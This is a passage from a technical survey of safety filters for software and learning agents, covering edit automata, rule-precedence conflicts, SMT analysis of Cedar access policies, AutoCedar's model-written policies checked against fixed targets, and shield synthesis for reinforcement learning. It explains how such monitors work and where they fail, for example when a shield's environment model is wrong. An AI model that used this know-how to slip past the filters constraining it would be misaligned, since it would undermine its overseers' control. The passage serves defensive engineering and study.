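Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce every reasonable "infinite renewal" property. An infinite run obeys such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do, and "reasonable" means that a program can check finite runs and that the empty run is valid. The class includes all safety properties, as well as transactions that must take effect as a whole or not at all. With two or more resources, it doesn't include the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. A program can overlap its openings and closings so that each resource gets closed but something is always open, and the monitor can then never safely release what it has stored.

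The monitor can store an action only if the program can continue without the real result. Ligatti and colleagues point out, for example, that a monitor can't pretend to have sent an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. Much of what a tool-using agent does is like this, because the agent needs the result of a lookup before it can choose its next call. *Shield Synthesis* (2015) rejects both halting and editing for hardware controllers, because its shields must correct an output at once and cannot add or drop time steps.

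### Order and precedence in rule lists

These results take the automaton as given, but administrators usually write lists of rules, and the rules overlap. Three common schemes decide which rule wins:

- First match: the rules have an order, and the first one whose condition holds decides. Many firewalls work this way.
- Priority: each rule has a rank, and the highest-ranking rule that applies decides. First match is the special case in which no two rules have the same rank. Rules of equal rank can still conflict.
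- Deny-overrides: if any rule that applies refuses the request, the filter refuses it, whatever the order.

With a default verdict and a way to break ties between equal ranks, each scheme gives exactly one verdict for every request, so the filter as a whole automatically passes the two tests from the 1990s.

In the shop's rules, rule 2 refuses refunds to unverified customers and rule 3 allows refunds for returned items. A first-match filter refuses the woman with the kettle a refund if the rules are in numerical order, but allows it if the last two are swapped. A deny-overrides filter refuses it in either order. The filter gives a definite answer each time, and nothing alerts the shop that two of its rules conflict in her case.

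A filter with deny-overrides and a default of refusing allows an event e exactly when D(q, e), the set of verdicts on e, is {allow}. It refuses e when D(q, e) is {refuse}, {allow, refuse} or empty. The refusal alone doesn't show whether the applicable rules only called for refusal, conflicted with each other or didn't exist.

Precedence can also leave a rule with no effect. Suppose the shop wants to help customers like the woman with the kettle and adds a rule at the end of the list: "allow if the amount is small, the item is returned and the customer is not verified". With first match, rule 2 matches all such requests first, so the new rule is never applied. With deny-overrides, rule 2 always overrides the new rule.

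A solver can find such rules. In a first-match list with conditions φ₁, φ₂, …, rule i has an effect only if some request satisfies its condition and no earlier one, which means that the formula φᵢ ∧ ¬φ₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬φᵢ₋₁ has a solution. With deny-overrides, an allowing rule has an effect only if some request satisfies its condition and none of the refusing rules' conditions. Both searches can be as hard as the search for a gap.

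Finally, a filter can refuse requests that its authors meant to allow. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* (2025) gives an example in Cedar, the access-rule language of Amazon Web Services. A photo-sharing application has one rule that lets users view and comment on a photo if they own it, or if it is a PNG or JPG file and not private. To make this easier to read, a developer splits it into three rules:

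- Allow owners to view and comment on their photos.
- Allow everyone to view and comment on PNG and JPG files.
- Forbid viewing and commenting on private photos.

Cedar uses deny-overrides, so the last rule in the new version locks owners out of their own private photos, even though the two versions look equivalent. A test for overlapping rules, like those of the 1990s, would have flagged this, but also many harmless pairs, because people using a deny-overrides language write refusals to make exceptions to permissions. AWS's analyser instead compared the new rules with the old one and reported that they were less permissive. The fix attaches the exception for private photos only to the second rule.

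### The amount of exactly 100

Comparisons of this kind need a solver that can handle data other than yes/no fields. Suppose a filter has two rules about an amount x, which can be any real number: allow if x is below 100, and refuse if x is above 100.

To look for a conflict, an analyser gives the SMT solver the formula

x < 100 ∧ x > 100.

The solver needs a number that is both below and above 100. It finds that the two bounds contradict each other and reports that there is no solution. This proves that the rules agree for all of the infinitely many amounts. To look for a gap, the analyser negates both conditions:

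¬(x < 100) ∧ ¬(x > 100).

This is the same as x ≥ 100 and x ≤ 100, and the solver returns x = 100. Tests with random real amounts would almost certainly have missed that value, though customers may well ask for a refund of exactly 100 euros.

Whether the rules leave a gap can also depend on the type of the amount. Suppose the rules are "allow up to 100" and "refuse from 100.01". If the amount x is a real number, the solver can return 100.005 as a gap, but if amounts are in whole cents, there is no gap.

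Researchers first applied such methods to access rules written in XACML, a standard language based on XML. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) mentions two early analysers. Margrave represented rules as decision diagrams, and a tool by Hughes and Bultan translated them for a SAT solver. Each handled only part of XACML, and the SAT translation could miss real faults and report false ones.

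Zelkova, which Backes and colleagues described in 2018, uses SMT solving to find misconfigured policies, the sets of rules that control access to AWS's cloud services. It turns a policy into a formula describing the requests it allows, so that a solver can compare two policies or find a request on which they differ. Administrators can check some properties of a policy without writing formulas. Since 2024, for example, AWS has offered a ready-made check of whether a policy gives the public access to a resource.

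### Cedar and its analyser

Cedar is a general-purpose language, so developers can use it for their own applications as well as for cloud services. Amazon released it as open source in May 2023 and announced the release in *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023). Each Cedar rule permits or forbids an action by a principal (who is asking) on a resource, and it may add conditions. A forbid rule overrides any permit rule, and Cedar denies any request that no rule permits.

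A schema declares the types of users and resources, their attributes and the actions that apply to them. This fixes the set of possible requests, which corresponds to E(q) in the definition of a filter. Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so the application has to supply that information if a rule depends on it.

Cedar is cautious except when a rule causes an error, for instance by reading an attribute that doesn't exist. Cedar then ignores the rule, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains. Ignoring a permit leads at worst to an unwanted refusal, but ignoring a forbid can let through a request it was meant to stop. An optional validator prevents most such errors by checking the rules against the schema beforehand. For example, it requires a rule to check that an optional attribute is present before reading it.

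The schema also allows questions about every possible request at once. A symbolic compiler translates the rules into a formula, and an SMT solver searches for a request that answers the question.

| Question | The solver looks for a request that | If there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | the first rule set allows and the second refuses | the second set allows everything the first does |
| Equivalence | exactly one of the two sets allows | the two sets always give the same verdict |
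| Emptiness | the set allows | the set refuses everything |
| Shadowed permit | satisfies this permit but not a particular other one | the other permit makes this one redundant |
| Overridden permit | satisfies the permit but not a particular forbid | the permit never has any effect |

These questions don't include a search for gaps, because Cedar's default fills them all. But a rule writer can switch the default off with a small trick. She makes a copy of the rules, changes every forbid in it to a permit and checks whether the copy is equivalent to a policy that permits everything. If it isn't, the solver returns a request to which no rule applies. With the two rules about the amount, it would return 100. (Cedar has no real numbers, so the amount would be a whole number or a decimal.)

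The analyser that AWS published with the compiler in 2025 also reports actions that the rules never allow. This is a weaker check than testing whether a filter is non-blocking. Suppose one of the shop's rules permits the verification tool, but another forbids every tool call, including that one, until the customer is verified. The analyser reports no fault, because the rules allow the verification tool for customers who are already verified. To find the fault, the solver would have to search for a situation in which the rules refuse every action.

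Cutler and colleagues left out several common language features to make sure that the solver can always answer:

- Cedar has no general loops. A rule can test whether a set contains a given element, but it can't search the set for an element with some property.
- Rules can add and subtract whole numbers but multiply them only by a constant. The numbers have 64 bits, so their range is limited too, and the undecidability proofs of Menghi and colleagues don't apply.
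- Text matching is limited to simple wildcard patterns, such as all names ending in ".png".
- One type of user or resource cannot be a subtype of another.

By contrast, Rego, a popular language for the same purpose, is based on Datalog, a logic programming language that allows recursive rules. No algorithm can decide, for every pair of Datalog programs, whether the two are equivalent.

In Cedar, teams can belong to other teams, but never in a circle. Without this fact, the solver may report a request in which team A belongs to team B and B to A, a false alarm of the kind that Czerny and Heimdahl traced to missing facts. Adding the statement "for every team, the team does not belong to itself" would exclude such requests, but statements about every team make the problem undecidable, and the solver may run out of time or give no answer. Cutler and colleagues observed that a rule can refer to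 only a finite number of teams, users and resources, so the compiler states the membership facts only for those, which is enough to exclude the false alarms.

A proof on paper shows that the translation misses no difference between two policies and reports no impossible ones. AWS later checked the proof by computer. In tests on three example applications, translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average. These examples are small. On larger rule sets, the solver is guaranteed to finish, but not to finish quickly.

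### Fixing the target before a model writes the rules

A developer who reorganises old rules can check whether the new version is equivalent to the old one. A developer who writes new rules usually has no earlier policy to compare them with, only a document in ordinary language. Some systems that translate an agent's instructions into Cedar therefore check only for general faults, such as conflicts.

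Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, define what the policy will be checked against before a model writes it. A language model restates each requirement in the document as a short Cedar condition, which a person or another model approves or rejects. An ordinary program then uses the approved conditions to compute what the policy must allow and what it may allow. The model that writes the policy cannot change these limits.

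In their running example, a musician shares an album through a web app. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track that is under embargo. Fans may stream released tracks, and the app refuses everything else. For each action, AutoCedar computes two kinds of limit:

- A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow. Downloads have two floors, one for band members and one for the producer, and both exclude tracks under embargo.
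- A ceiling is a set of requests that the policy must not go beyond. If the document lists every way to get permission, the ceiling is the union of the floors, so the policy must allow exactly those requests. If the list is open, only general restrictions such as the embargo act as ceilings.

This brings possible gaps to the reviewer, who has to say whether the list for each action is exhaustive when the document doesn't make it clear. If requirements contradict each other, the floor is empty, and AutoCedar then identifies a smallest set of conditions that cannot all hold. A partial overlap still needs human or model judgement, because a restriction that removes only some of the requests another sentence allows makes the floor smaller but not empty, whether or not anyone intended that.

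Once the target is fixed, the symbolic compiler compares each version of the policy against it. If a version fails, the model receives the request that caused the failure and an instruction to make the policy tighter or looser. Vatsa and colleagues demonstrated this by deleting the embargo rule. The solver returned a request in which the producer downloads a track under embargo, and the instruction was to tighten the policy.

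They first tried this last stage alone on 221 tasks that already had a schema and a target. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both produced a passing policy for every task, in an average of 1.67 and 2.51 attempts respectively. On 100 of the tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 85 with one attempt and only the schema and written description. It passed 94 with the verifier's ordinary messages and all 100 with AutoCedar's more specific feedback. These results show that models can meet a formal target, but they don't test whether AutoCedar can derive the right target from a document.

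Another test compared AutoCedar with having the same model write the policy directly. It used 200 other cases, each with a written requirement, a schema and a reference policy hidden from both methods. AutoCedar's policy was equivalent to the reference in 178 cases (89%), compared with 132 (66%) for the directly written policy. Three AutoCedar runs did not finish. In the remaining 19 cases, AutoCedar's policy passed every check but was still wrong, because the target it was checked against was wrong. In 16 of these, a floor required the policy to allow requests that the reference denies. In two, a ceiling was too low, so it ruled out requests that the reference allows, and one case had both faults.

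It is unsurprising that the errors came from the targets, because when a list is exhaustive, the floors and the ceiling coincide, and the target determines the policy before the model writes any of it. Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that simply joining the floors together would satisfy any target that AutoCedar computes. The hard part is reading the document correctly. Their 89% figure may be optimistic for real documents, since the requirements were written by a language model from structured specifications and were more explicit than usual.

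They also derived 316 requests with expected verdicts from real requirements for course registration, conference management and health records. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of the requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation could express 253 but decided only 109 correctly. Nearly all of this difference came from the health records, where direct generation got 51 of 189 right, compared with 58 of 64 on the other two sets.

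The reviewer also has to check the schema, because its vocabulary limits what any later rule can express. If the schema for the music app records only that a user has the role "band member", a member of any band can download the album. To restrict downloads to the right band, the schema must link each track to its album, the album to its band and the band to its members. If the reviewer approves the simpler version, no later check will reveal the mistake. The target also doesn't cover actions missing from the document. Cedar refuses these by default, but if the model adds a rule that permits one, the rule passes all the checks.

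## From 2015: building a filter by solving a game

The methods so far search for faults in rules that somebody has written, whereas shield synthesis builds the filter automatically. People state what must never happen and describe how the environment can behave, and a program computes which actions to permit in each situation. The program treats this as a game against the environment, because a permitted action has to be safe whatever the environment does next. *Shield Synthesis* introduced the idea in 2015 for hardware designs too complex to verify, and in 2017 Alshiekh and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning.

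### Two harmless rules for a water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues use a 100-litre hot-water tank as their running example. An agent sets the inflow valve every second and tries to save heating energy. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and not at all when it is closed. Up to 1 litre flows out per second in either case. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each position for at least three seconds.

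An engineer might turn these requirements into two filter rules by hand. For simplicity, suppose levels are whole litres and the safe range is 1 to 99.

- Level rule: refuse an action that could take the level below 1 or above 99 within the next second.
- Valve rule: refuse to switch the valve if it has been in its position for less than three seconds.

The filter allows everything else. Suppose the level is 95, the valve has been closed for a minute and the agent opens it. In the worst case, the tank gains 2 litres per second and loses none.

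| Second | Level | Valve so far | Verdict on "open" | Verdict on "closed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | closed for a minute | allow | allow |
| 1 | 97 | open for 1 second | allow | refuse (valve rule) |
| 2 | 99 | open for 2 seconds | refuse (level rule) | refuse (valve rule) |

At second 2 the agent has no permitted action. A pairwise conflict check finds nothing, because no action ever gets opposite verdicts. A search for empty permitted sets would find the last row, but by then it is too late. The mistake was opening the valve at second 0, which neither rule forbade.

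The valve has to stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres, so the filter must refuse to open it above level 93. Three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3 litres, so the filter must also refuse to close it below level 4. Alshiekh and colleagues' algorithm finds both limits, though the requirements don't mention them.

### Removing the losing positions

The algorithm takes two automata as input. The first, a safety automaton, follows the observations and actions and enters an error state as soon as they break a requirement. The second models the environment by describing what can happen after each action. Alshiekh and colleagues call this model an abstraction because it only needs to cover what matters for safety. In the tank example, the model leaves out the heater.

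The algorithm combines the two automata into a game whose positions are pairs of their states. In slightly simplified notation, let Next(g, a) be the set of positions that can follow position g if the filter lets action a through. Let W₀ be the set of all positions in which no requirement has been broken. The algorithm then repeats one step:

Wᵢ₊₁ = { g ∈ Wᵢ : some action a has Next(g, a) ⊆ Wᵢ }.

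In each round, the algorithm removes every position from which every action might lead outside the current set. It stops when a round removes nothing. The remaining positions form the winning region, W, and the filter permits an action a in position g exactly when Next(g, a) ⊆ W.

We can do this by hand for the tank. A position consists of the level, the valve's setting and how long the valve has had that setting (one second, two seconds, or three or more), so there are 99 × 6 = 594 positions.

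- Round 1 removes the positions in which the valve has been open for one or two seconds and the level is 98 or 99. The valve has to stay open, and the tank may overflow. It also removes those in which the valve has been closed for one or two seconds and the level is 1.
- Round 2 removes the positions in which the valve has been open for one second and the level is 96 or 97, because a second later the tank may be in a position that round 1 removed. For the same reason, it removes the one in which the valve has been closed for one second and the level is 2.
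- Round 3 removes nothing.

Only nine positions are lost, and they produce the limits of 93 and 4. If the valve opens at level 94, the tank may be at 96 a second later with the valve still locked open, a position that round 2 removed. Alshiekh and colleagues encode the game a little differently, with 602 positions, most of which are also winning.

If the starting position is in W, the resulting filter has the properties defined at the beginning, and the proof is short:

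- It is complete and conflict-free, because Next(g, a) either lies inside W or doesn't. Every action therefore gets exactly one verdict.
- It never leaves W, because it starts there and each permitted action leads only to positions in W.
- It is non-blocking. If a position in W had no permitted action, another round would remove it, but the algorithm stopped because a round removed nothing.

The filter also refuses no more actions than necessary. Each refused action could lead either to an immediate failure or to a position that the algorithm removed in some round i, from which the environment can force a failure within i steps, whatever the filter does. All of this holds only if the environment behaves as the model describes.

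### Requirements that cannot all be met

If the algorithm removes the starting position, the requirements are unrealizable, and no filter can enforce them. The environment then has what the 2017 journal version of *Shield Synthesis* calls a counterstrategy, a way of playing that beats every filter. Unrealizability is the general form of conflict between requirements. If two requirements demand opposite things at the same moment, the environment wins in a single step. Other conflicts can take the environment many steps to exploit, and can involve more than two requirements.

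Suppose we replace the tank with a tiny one that starts at level 3 with the valve closed and free to move. There are four requirements:

- Not dry: the level never falls below 1.
- Not full: the level never rises above 6.
- Stay open: after opening, the valve stays open for at least three seconds.
- Stay closed: after closing, the valve stays closed for at least three seconds.

The counterstrategy is to drain one litre per second while the valve is closed, and to add two litres per second and drain none while it is open. The filter has to let the valve open before the level falls below 1 litre. After three seconds with the valve open, the level is at least 1 + 6 = 7 litres.

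To find out which requirements clash, we can drop them one at a time and solve the game again each time. If the remaining requirements are still unrealizable, we leave the dropped one out for good. If they are now realizable, we put it back.

- Without "not dry", the valve can simply stay closed, so we put "not dry" back.
- Without "not full", the valve can open and stay open, so we put "not full" back.
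- Without "stay open", the valve can open whenever the level is below 4 and close again at 4 or 5, so we put "stay open" back.
- Without "stay closed", the counterstrategy still works, so we leave "stay closed" out.

The other three requirements form a minimal clashing set, meaning that they can't all be met together, but any two of them can. A check of every pair would therefore find no conflict, even if it solved the full game for each pair.

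One pass is enough because dropping a requirement never makes the game harder for the filter. If a requirement was necessary for the clash when the set was larger, it is still necessary in the smaller set. With n requirements, the method solves n games. It finds a minimal set but not always the smallest one, and testing the requirements in another order may give a different set. It also doesn't identify which of the clashing requirements to relax.

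### Correcting as little as possible

The hardware designs in *Shield Synthesis* do many useful things that the shield's short list of requirements doesn't mention. A shield could meet those requirements by replacing every output with a safe one of its own, but that would make the design useless. *Shield Synthesis* therefore requires minimal interference, which means the shield changes an output only when it has to and for as short a time as possible. It steps in when an output would leave the winning region, because waiting until a requirement is broken could be too late for any correction.

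How a shield corrects one output can determine whether it has to correct the next. Suppose a controller runs the traffic lights at a crossing of two roads. The lights must never both be green, and both must be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. While both lights are red, the controller wrongly outputs green for both. If the shield allows green only for the second road and the controller's next output is green for the first road alone, the shield has to intervene again. If the shield instead keeps both lights red, it can let that next output through unchanged.

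A k-stabilizing shield limits this effect by departing from the design's outputs for at most k steps in a row after a wrong output. A wrong output doesn't reveal which permitted output the design should have produced, so the shield tracks all the possibilities until later outputs determine which is right. If a second wrong output arrives during the recovery, the shield switches to a fail-safe mode that still enforces the requirements but no longer minimizes its changes.

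Keeping track of the possibilities takes a lot of computing time. *Shield Synthesis* tried nine combinations of requirements for a circuit that shares a data bus between components. The tool produced shields for six of them in 0.1 to 242 seconds. The other three reached the one-hour limit, although the automata for their requirements had only 12 to 23 states.

For some realizable requirements, no finite k works. Suppose a design must always output A or always output B, and its first output is neither. The shield has to pick one, say A. If the design then outputs B forever, the shield has to overrule it forever because of a single mistake. For such cases, the 2017 version adds "admissible" shields, which choose the correction that can end soonest if the design's later outputs happen to allow it.

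If the system is outside the winning region, no shield can guarantee safety, because the environment can force a violation whatever the shield outputs. A shield built this way prevents the agent from taking the system out of that region, but if something else does, such as a broken valve, the shield cannot guarantee a return.

### Learning behind a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on five learning tasks, all in simulation.

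| Task | What the shield enforces | Time to compute the shield | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot visiting regions on a 9×9 grid | no crashes; no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 seconds | only unshielded agents received negative rewards |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | no crashes | 0.6 seconds | only unshielded agents received negative rewards |
| Car driving around a block | no crashes into walls | 2 seconds | the unshielded car was still crashing at the end; the shielded car never crashed |
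| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | surface before the oxygen runs out; don't surface with enough oxygen and no divers | not stated | no violations, and no change in performance |
| Water tank | level limits and minimum valve times | under 1 second | all agents found an optimal policy, the shielded ones much sooner |

Shielded agents often learned faster, partly because they could submit several actions in order of preference and the shield would carry out the first safe one. If an agent ranks three actions and all are unsafe, the shield picks a fourth, and the agent learns about all four in one step. On the 15×9 grid, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe choices found the best path. Large penalties without a shield worked less well, and on the 9×9 grid an agent trained that way never reached the maximum reward.

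These results are encouraging but not very precise, because Alshiekh and colleagues present them mostly as reward curves. The shield also does not have to interpret raw input in these tasks. In Seaquest, the agent receives only the screen image, while the shield gets the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need sensors and a labelling step, and either could introduce errors.

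### When the model is wrong

The main objection to this approach is that its guarantee covers only the model. If the tank's inflow can reach 3 litres per second instead of 2, the filter still lets the valve open at level 93, and three seconds later the level may be 102. The filter also doesn't become more cautious when it detects a departure from the model. Alshiekh and colleagues require the filter to work only in environments that fit the model, so they count any departure as a win for the filter, which then permits every action.

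They acknowledge that needing a model is the method's main drawback, but argue that it is unavoidable, because without one there is no way to know which actions are unsafe. This is right, but it doesn't help an engineer whose model leaves something out. She can widen the model's ranges as a precaution, but the filter then blocks more actions. With an inflow of up to 3 litres, for example, the filter stops the valve from opening above level 90.

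Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, show how badly a shield can fail when its model is wrong. They trained agents on a modified Seaquest in which the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step. A shield computed for that rate kept the oxygen from running out in every training episode. In the evaluation, consumption doubled partway through, and the same shield failed in every episode.

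A shield built from a crude model can still be useful if nobody needs a proof. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026) built a shield for a simulated lunar lander from a flat grid on which each control action moves the craft by one cell. The real dynamics are much more complex, but with a well-chosen setting the shielded lander landed safely on its pad in 87% of 200 runs. Unlike an ordinary safety shield, this one also steers the lander toward a goal. Each time the agent passes up an action that would bring it closer to the pad, the shield makes that action more likely at the next opportunity.

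### Accepting a limited risk

In many environments, every useful action carries some risk. A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a failure, however unlikely, and may leave the agent with very few actions. Probabilistic shields use a model with a probability for each outcome, known as a Markov decision process (MDP), and allow some risk.

A common version, the δ-shield, compares each action with the safest one available and refuses it if it raises the risk by more than a set factor. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that this does not limit the risk of a whole run. One of its examples can be read as a route with two optional shortcuts, each with a 10% risk of a crash, and a final stretch with an unavoidable 10% risk. Suppose the shield permits up to twice the minimum risk, and the limit for the whole run is 20%. At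 each shortcut, taking it and then playing safe gives a 19% risk from that point, compared with 10% for the safest choice, so the shield permits both. An agent that takes both shortcuts has a 27.1% risk of crashing, which is over the limit.

A better rule would not solve the problem completely. Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave alone every agent that already stays within it. Their example for a limit of 50% is a fork where chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability. Each side has a safe action and one that leads to certain disaster. An agent that chooses disaster on only one side, left or right, stays within the limit, but an agent that chooses it on both sides does not.

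Suppose an agent on the left is about to choose disaster. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with an agent that would have been safe on the right. If it permits the action, it has to block disaster on the right, which interferes with an agent that chooses disaster only there. The shield observes only one run, but the limit depends on what the agent would have done in all the others.

The shields that Heck and colleagues propose instead always respect the limit, but they sometimes interfere with a safe agent. Their method first permits only the safest choices, then goes through a log of what the agent has tried to do. It adds a choice to the permitted set if no agent restricted to the enlarged set could exceed the limit. An online version collects the log as it runs, but it must update the shield only between runs. At the fork, a shield that updated during a run could permit disaster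 on the left in one run and on the right in another. Each updated shield would be safe by itself, but an agent that always chose disaster would be allowed to do so every time.

In one test, a drone had to deliver parcels with a crash risk of at most 20%. Without a shield, a reckless agent had a 24% chance of crashing.

| Shield | Share of the agent's choices permitted | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
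| Classical | 20.7% | 0% |
| δ-shield (additive variant) | 100% | 24.0% |
| Heck and colleagues, built from a log | 65.6% | 20.0% |
| Heck and colleagues, updated between runs | 53.8% | 16.0% |

In a power-management task with a limit of 1%, the δ-shield again blocked nothing and left the risk at 47.9%.

Even a guaranteed limit applies only to a single run, and only if the model's probabilities are exactly right. A limit of 1% per run still allows a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 independent runs.

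### Estimating the probabilities from samples

Exact probabilities are rarely available. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate them from samples and build a shield that allows for the error. For each state and action, they record how often each next state follows and compute an interval that contains the true probability with high confidence. The shield assumes the worst probabilities within these intervals. If every interval contains the true probability, the risk limit holds in the real environment. In their experiments, they set the confidence that all the intervals are correct to 95%.

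Their shield gives the agent a risk budget. With each action, the agent proposes a budget for each possible next state. The shield accepts the action if each state's budget covers the minimum risk that state carries and the worst-case average of these budgets stays within the agent's remaining budget. At the fork, an agent with a budget of 50% can assign 100% to the left and nothing to the right, which averages to 50%. It may then choose disaster on the left but not on the right. If the samples only show that the probability of going left is between 45% and 55%, it can assign at most 91% to the left, because 0.55 × 0.91 is about 0.5.

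Under some technical conditions, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield, besides being safe, admits every policy that is safe under the worst-case probabilities. This doesn't contradict Heck and colleagues' theorem, because their shields use only what the agent does in the current run, whereas the agent here has to commit in advance to how much risk it will take on each branch.

The method still needs some prior knowledge. The safety-relevant states must be known and finite in number, so intervals around the probabilities don't help if, for example, the model has no variable for methane. Samples also can't prove that an event is impossible, since it may be too rare to have come up. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that one knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. If the lower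 bounds for the observed next states add up to more than one minus that minimum, no other next state is possible, because its probability would be below the minimum.

The experiments used two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. The robust shields met the required safety level. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often missed that level with small and moderate samples, although it frequently earned high rewards. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no robust shield existed. Each safety figure comes from only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence for the method than these measurements are. The samples also came from a simulator, and the confidence level doesn't cover differences between the simulator and the real world.

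### Repairing the specification during operation

Georgescu and colleagues let the filter change its requirements when the environment breaks an assumption. They write specifications in GR(1), a restricted logical form in which the system must meet certain guarantees if the environment meets certain assumptions. Synthesis from GR(1) takes polynomial time, which is fast enough to compute a new filter during operation.

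One of their examples is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. Its specification includes two guarantees and an assumption:

- If the water is high, the pump is on in the next step.
- If there is methane, the pump is off in the next step, because it could cause an explosion.
- Assumption: high water and methane never occur together.

The specification is realizable only because of the assumption. Without it, the two guarantees form a minimal clashing set, because the pump would have to be both on and off when high water and methane occur together.

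When a monitor detects high water and methane together, the system pauses the agent and starts the repair. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened, in this case by dropping the third line. A synthesis tool then checks whether the guarantees are still realizable. They are not, so the tool produces a counterstrategy, which the learning program uses to weaken the guarantees. The first guarantee becomes "if the water is high and there is no methane, the pump is on in the next step", and the synthesis tool computes a new shield.

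In tests with ten training runs per method, high water and methane never coincided during training but could do so afterwards. A fixed shield that enforced both original guarantees, and let the agent act freely when they conflicted, achieved full compliance in training and none afterwards. The self-repairing shield complied in every episode of both phases, with a similar reward (−765 compared with −747). But Georgescu and colleagues measured compliance against the repaired guarantees, so the test shows that the system can reach a particular repair, not that the repair is right. Running the pump in methane to prevent a flood would be equally valid logically. They chose the other repair because they consider an explosion worse, and somebody has to make that judgement before the repair can be automated.

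The repair also begins only after an assumption has failed, and some assumptions never visibly fail. For example, "the methane will eventually clear" is not a safety property, so the monitor can at most issue a warning.

In the Seaquest test, the self-repairing shield switched to a stricter version once the oxygen began to fall twice as fast, and the submarine never ran out. But Georgescu and colleagues timed the change so that the original guarantees could still be met. In their model, surfacing from the maximum depth of 92 takes 23 upward moves, which use 46 units of oxygen at the doubled rate, and the change came when 48 units were left. If the change had come with 40 units left, no repair could have saved a submarine at that depth.

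## From 2021: filters over numbers and other infinite data

The game for the water tank had 594 positions because it treated the level as a whole number of litres. A real tank's level can be any number in its range, so there are infinitely many positions, and an algorithm that lists them never finishes. An engineer can round the values to a grid, but she has to choose the grid by hand and allow for the rounding error. With many sensors, even a coarse grid has too many points to list. A robot with 23 distance sensors, each rounded to ten values, has 10²³ possible readings.

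A formula can describe infinitely many positions. "The valve has been open for one second and the level is above 95" covers every position from which the tank may overflow before the valve can close again. As with the refund of exactly 100 euros, a solver can reason about such conditions without trying the values one by one. An infinite input space can therefore be fully checkable, provided it has a decidable description, meaning one for which some algorithm always answers the questions correctly. Numbers with addition and comparison have such a description, unlike a customer's email.

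### Temporal logic with numbers in it

Engineers often write requirements for shields in linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas combine true-or-false statements about the steps of a run. Besides "and", "or" and "not", LTL has operators for time:

- □p: p holds at every step from now on.
- ○p: p holds at the next step.
- p U q: q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step until then.

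Temporal logic modulo theories keeps these operators but replaces the plain statements with conditions from a theory. A theory is a set of values with its operations and comparisons, such as the whole numbers with addition and "less than". In a run, every variable has a value at every step, and a condition such as y ≤ x is true at a step if the values at that step satisfy it. The environment sets some of the variables and the system sets the others.

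Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, build shields from such formulas. In their running example, the environment chooses a whole number x at each step, and the agent responds with a whole number y. There are two requirements:

- If x is below 10, the next y is above 9.
- If x is at least 10, y is at most x in the same step.

As a formula, this is □[(x < 10 → ○(y > 9)) ∧ (x ≥ 10 → y ≤ x)]. It is realizable because an agent that always outputs 10 meets both requirements.

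### From an infinite game to a finite one

Boolean abstraction, which Andoni Rodríguez and César Sánchez introduced in 2023, finds such a solution automatically by translating the formula into ordinary LTL.

A yes/no variable replaces each numeric condition, with p standing for x < 10, q for y > 9 and r for y ≤ x. The requirements become "if p, then q at the next step" and "if not p, then r".

This step adds the combinations of q and r that can occur. Each input x allows only some of them, and a solver groups the inputs by which combinations they allow.

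| Input | q and r | q but not r | r but not q | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 8 | impossible | possible | possible | possible |
| x = 9 | impossible | possible | possible | impossible |
| x ≥ 10 | possible | possible | possible | impossible |

For example, "neither" means that y is greater than x but at most 9, which is possible only if some whole number lies in that range. Three rows now cover all of the infinitely many inputs.

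At each step of the finite game, the environment picks a row and the filter picks a combination that is possible in that row. The filter only has to remember whether the last x was below 10. If it was, the filter needs q, and if the new x is at least 10, it also needs r. The last row allows q and r together, so the filter wins. The translation preserves realizability, so the filter can win the finite game exactly when it can win the original one.

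If the last x was below 10 and the new x is 10, the filter's strategy requires q and r. A solver then searches for a number y above 9 and at most 10, and returns 10.

In one run, the inputs are 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10, and the agent proposes 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11. The filter lets the first four answers through. At the last step, y must be above 9 because the previous input was 5, and at most 10 because the current input is 10. The filter replaces 11 with 10, the only permitted value.

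A naive abstraction would leave out the table and treat the three variables as unrelated. Czerny and Heimdahl's yes/no checker treated linked comparisons this way, which caused false alarms. In a game, the effect depends on which player controls r, the variable that compares the two players' numbers. If the environment controls r, it can make both p and r false, which immediately breaks the second requirement. The program then reports that no filter exists, even though a filter that always answers 10 would work.

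If the filter controls r, the naive abstraction can make unrealizable requirements look realizable, which is a more dangerous error. Suppose the second requirement says that y must be less than x, and r stands for y < x. If x is 9 and then 10, y has to be a whole number above 9 and below 10, so no filter can succeed. The requirements still look realizable under the naive abstraction, because the filter can set both q and r to true. In a theory where y can be any real number, the stricter requirements are in fact realizable, because 9.5 always works.

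### Interfering less and answering faster

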